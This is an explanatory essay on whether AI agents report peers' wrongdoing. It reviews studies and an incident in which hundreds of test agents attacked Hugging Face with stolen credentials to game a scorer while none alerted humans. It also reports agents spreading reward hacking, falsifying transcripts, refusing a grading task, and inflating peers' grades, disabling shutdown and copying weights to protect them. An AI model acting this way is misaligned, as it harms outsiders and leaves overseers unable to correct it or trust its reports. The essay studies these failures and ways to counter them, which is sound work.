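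The closest test is another of Avalon's games, in which eight agents formed two teams. Each agent could keep its tokens, give them to its own team, spend them to hurt the other team, or put them into a common pool that benefited all eight. As training went on, the agents spent much less on hurting the other team and mostly kept their tokens or gave them to their own team. The common pool never received more than 1%.

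## Whether AI agents report one another

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The rule against such attacks protected outsiders, namely Hugging Face, its customers and the people running the test. About 1,200 agents shared the message board where the attack developed, and none of them told a human.

Silence like this can have several causes. An agent may not notice what a peer is doing, or may notice and see nothing wrong. It may object to the peer but tell nobody outside the group. Even if it reports the peer, it may tell someone who can't or won't act. Suppose agents notice 80% of their peers' violations, recognise 90% of those as wrong and report 30% of the ones they recognise, and humans stop half of the violations reported to them. Only about 11% of all violations are then stopped. Raising the reporting rate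 to 90% would triple that share, while perfect noticing would raise it only to 13.5%.

### The message board

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone and exploit one specified flaw in a target program, but this was impossible for many of the targets. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and some discovered that they could leave one another messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most wanted to find out how the scorer worked.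 They had misunderstood it, and could have passed by handing in answers they had already obtained by cheating.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. A third refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

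A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. One thought it was not its task to report exposed credentials. Others saw no way to reach a person but did not look for a way. Some treated the message board as the authority, including one that saw a private key in the logs and called on the board for urgent containment.

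About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, so their silence may be closer to one decision repeated many times than to hundreds of separate ones.

### Rules for the group and rules for outsiders

These agents could keep rules. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared work, and often respected them. When a file that one agent maintained disappeared, a teammate with a spare copy announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing it. The system sometimes failed, for example when an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them.

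They also made sacrifices to help one another cheat. Agents running out of time volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that the rest could learn from the result. When some wavered, others pressed them to keep their promises. METR did not notice agents free-riding on the others' work. The same behavior would benefit a group of herders trying to keep to a rule.

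On one occasion, the agents did enforce a rule that protected an outsider. An agent had gained access to an email account and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first obeyed. The vetoing agent went by the name 38148C, as did the agent that had found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's data, so it evidently did not object to the break-in.

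The investigation has important limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public details from the published version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators had to rely on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that the agents had falsified. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the investigation did not cover this question.

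If an agent had alerted OpenAI's staff, the alert would probably have come to light in some other way. The absence of reports is therefore more certain than the agents' reasons for staying silent, since the evidence for those reasons is an AI's summary of a handful of cases.

### Nobody checks the whole

The attack was obvious to agents on the message board, but a team doing ordinary work may never look for the harm it is causing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on tasks where safety conflicts with a business goal. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible on the data provided. Each team had a manager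 and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and each programmer built one part of the program.

The teams' programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs when the model was Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how safely a team of its copies will work.

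In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, and so to discover that it missed patients. When teams did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use for bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher on safety than teams. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points.

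Having the programmers review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program was not enough either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped much more.

| Change to the team | Average gain in safety score over an ordinary team |
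|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15 points |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 points |

In Diekmann and Przepiorka's theft game, groups likewise punished more thefts when everyone could tell which victim was expected to act. But a safety lead who can overrule the others is no longer quite their peer. The programmers also had not broken any rule, and users often want agents to stick to their assignments. The Claude experiment is good evidence that teams of these models can overlook harm, but only indirect evidence of how they would treat a member that misbehaved.

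### Warning the others

An agent that notices a peer cheating can object without involving anyone outside the group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested the effect of such objections across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of which were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

The agents wrote short programs and ran them against a set of tests. One test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and told the agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. In many of the experiments, the agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those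 with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Rejecting a cheat did surprisingly little to stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. In another, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat had received a penalty. The agents may have had little reason to fear a penalty themselves, and a rejected cheat still showed them code that passed the test. In most of the experiments, the record also marked honest programs as rejected because they failed the faulty test, so a rejection may not have looked much like a punishment.

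Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating. A chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18. In another experiment, where the record showed a single cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 when one teammate did, and 2 when two did. Warnings worked better if they came early, before the cheat had been accepted. When the record gave no verdict on the cheat, 20% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

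These warnings contained no threat. They may have worked like the clear public rules in Weingast's model, by establishing what counted as a violation before the agents settled on something else. An early warning also takes far less effort than punishing a defector.

Vaid planted the warnings, so the experiments show what an objection can do but not how often agents will object. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) let the agents decide whether to object. Each team had three copies of a model and a fourth member whose messages the researchers had written. Each agent had a programming task with one faulty test, much as in Vaid's experiments. In 140 of the 420 teams, the fourth member said in the team chat that it had faked its result to pass the test and that everyone did this.

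Of the 420 agents in those 140 teams, 332 read the message. Only two, both copies of Claude Opus 5.5, replied by urging the agent that had cheated to admit it. The instructions told agents not to discuss their own tasks in the chat, which may have discouraged some from replying.

### Telling the user

Far more agents told the user. Each had to write a final report on its work, and Ozer and colleagues counted how many of these reports mentioned the fourth member's cheating. In the half of the teams that had been told a human auditor reviewed the chat, 31.0% of agents reported the peer, compared with 29.0% in the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the choice of model had a much larger effect.

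| Model | Cheated after the peer's confession | Reported the peer, no auditor | Reported the peer, auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Five models from other companies | 77–100% | 0–20% | 0–20% |

Together, the five other models produced only about 18 reports from 300 agents. Sixty of those agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They submitted their work as soon as their tests passed and never opened the message, so they reported nothing because they had not noticed anything to report.

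The behavior of the two Claude models is the best evidence so far that AI agents will expose a peer to protect an outsider without a reward. But reporting was about as easy as it could be, since the peer had confessed, the agent was writing to the user anyway, and nobody could retaliate. An agent that had to look for someone to tell, or that needed the peer's help for its next task, might behave differently.

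The Claude agents also had no cheating of their own to hide. An agent that has faked a result invites questions about its own work if it reports a peer for doing the same. This would give the agents that cheated a motive not to report one another, which fits Mohseni's assumption that misaligned monitors report nobody. But with only seven models, it is hard to tell whether cheating kept agents from reporting others or whether the training that made Claude models honest about their own work also made them report others.

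Vaid similarly found that Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and that it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Reporting a bad test is easier than informing on a teammate, but it gives the user a chance to fix the problem that made cheating attractive.

The auditor had one unexpected effect. Agents that knew about it were about twice as likely to post in the chat about their own task, although the instructions forbade this (6.3% compared with 3.2%). Most of these posts pointed out the faulty test, and some were addressed to "the team lead". Ozer and colleagues suggest that the agents saw the auditor as an audience for their concerns. If so, naming a recipient might help agents like those in the Hugging Face attack that saw nobody they could tell. In this experiment, it did not clearly increase reports about a peer.

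### How reporting faded during training

An agent can keep refusing to do harm and still stop reporting others who do it. Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon's agents on total team reward and tested them in three situations where outsiders were at risk. They ran each test 30 times at ten points in training.

One test recreated the Hugging Face attack: other agents urged the group to join a cyberattack to get credit for a task that nobody could solve. In the second, engineers could either sign a doctored safety report on a product that might catch fire or tell the regulator. In the third, agents could take control from a committee of humans.

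The agents almost always refused to do anything harmful. None joined the attack or took control at any point in training, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. The agents' willingness to report changed much more.

| Training step | Runs in which an agent reported the attack | Runs in which an agent raised a concern with the inspector about control | Engineers who told the regulator |
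|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77% | 100% | 68% |
| 165–170 | 0–3% | 7% or less | 36–38% |
| 190 | 0% | 7% or less | 68% |
| 200 | 0% | 7% or less | 53% |

In the attack test, reports had almost ceased by step 150, but agents kept considering them. At least one agent considered alerting the people running the evaluation in 97–100% of runs until step 180, and in 70% of runs at step 200. The agents also had a tool for calling a halt, which they used only once in all the runs.

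The drop in the control test is harder to interpret because no agent took control, so there may have been less to report. In the attack test, by contrast, agents were openly recruiting others. The recruiters were copies of a fixed version of the model until step 180, and copies of the version under test after that. That switch can't explain the decline, since most of it happened before step 180.

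Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting faded because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. Reporting recovered among the engineers even though the same training never rewarded them for it, which is a reason for caution about this explanation.

Over the same period, the share of runs in which agents reviewed a teammate's work rose from 40% to 67%. Finding a teammate's honest mistake can increase the team's shared reward, but telling an inspector about a planned attack does not. The comparison is only suggestive, because the reviews took place during ordinary work and the reporting tests did not.

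Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding agents for reporting to outsiders. Idowu and colleagues propose bounties for peers whose reports an overseer confirms. They also propose watchers that do not compete with the other agents and earn rewards only for detecting collusion. These watchers would have less to gain from a peer's silence, but they would be more like hired guards than peers.

### When an honest grade shuts a peer down

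A monitor may be less willing to report honestly on a peer if the consequences for that peer are severe. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) put eight models in situations where following instructions would lead to another model's shutdown. In some, a critic agent had to grade a peer whose work was too poor to pass. In others, it had to clear files from a server that held the peer's weights.

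The critic learned about its past dealings with the peer from a company file or a stored memory. Dawn Song, who led the research, explained in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the peer. All eight models still protected it at least some of the time. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown process, behaved well only when they expected humans to be watching, or copied its weights to another server. They did this even for peers they recognised as uncooperative, but more often for cooperative ones, with rates as high as 99%.

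This differs from mutual leniency because nobody promised the critic anything in return. A good working relationship was enough to make it a less reliable monitor. This complicates proposals in which agents build up reputations with one another, because an agent may be least honest when grading the partners it knows best.

Some critics think the scenarios may have produced the result, since models can often tell when they are being tested. In a task where one agent decides another's fate, a file about how well the two get along is also a fairly strong hint about the test's purpose. According to AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, Yujin Potter replied that the researchers had never claimed the models were genuinely motivated to protect their peers. An inflated grade misleads the user whatever the motive, but the rates in staged scenarios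 are a poor guide to how often models would do this in ordinary work.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found effects in the same direction as the original in most scenarios. Its results were within 10 percentage points of the original for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Making a model reason for longer increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The exact rates therefore depend heavily on the model's settings, and perhaps on unannounced updates by its developer.

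The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the critic gave a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. They may be reluctant to harm anyone they have worked with. That would be less alarming than loyalty to other AIs, but it would make their grades just as inaccurate.

Separating the grade from the punishment might help. In Ali and Miller's model, permanent exclusion gives traders a reason to hide bad news, and a shorter punishment can make them honest again. An operator could similarly start with a milder consequence, such as more supervision, or keep the critic from knowing that a low grade means shutdown. Some Claude models refused the task openly because they considered shutting down the peer unethical. Open refusal also hinders oversight, but the user at least knows that the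 critic did not do the task.

### AI auditors

A user can also assign an AI to audit the others' work instead of waiting for one of them to report a problem. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer was a copy of GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the agents whose work it checked, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Copies of a model therefore do not always overlook one another's cheating, at least when someone has told one of them to check for it.

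GPT-5.6 Sol also did much better as a judge than as a teammate. It never opened the cheat's message while working on its own task. When Ozer and colleagues had it judge whether other agents' final reports mentioned the cheating, its decisions closely matched those of a human who had not seen its answers. An agent busy with another task may miss things that it would easily catch if it were assigned to check for them.

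METR had more mixed results with the same model. When it read transcripts for the investigators, which often ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project and given it a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, said that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

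The investigators did not catch the AI analysts lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. They also say they could not have studied so many transcripts in the time available without AI help.

The task probably explains much of the difference. Vaid's reviewer read a short program, while METR's analysts had to judge intentions across days of activity. AI auditors, like peers, seem to do best with rules about acts that are easy to recognise. It also helps to give them a precise question and to have humans check a sample of their answers.

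### What happens after a warning

A report or warning achieves little if nobody can act on it. Vaid cites a case study by Paglieri and others in which agents told the rest of their group about a cheat but had no tools to stop it from spreading. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, by contrast, the safety lead could change any part of the program. Agents that can stop a peer may do so by mistake, so an operator might let them pause a peer's work but have a human decide whether to end it.

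OpenAI first learned of the problem without any agent's help. On 4 July, agents put so much traffic through a shared system that it failed, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI replaced the system, which erased the messages agents had left there. It let tests restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving one another messages again.

The attack wound down after many of the agents suddenly stopped running early on 12 July. METR could not determine why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. An agent had posted working Hugging Face credentials on the board on the morning of 10 July, about 19 hours before the first successful break-in. If any agent had told a human then, Hugging Face could have spent those hours cancelling the credentials and looking for intruders.
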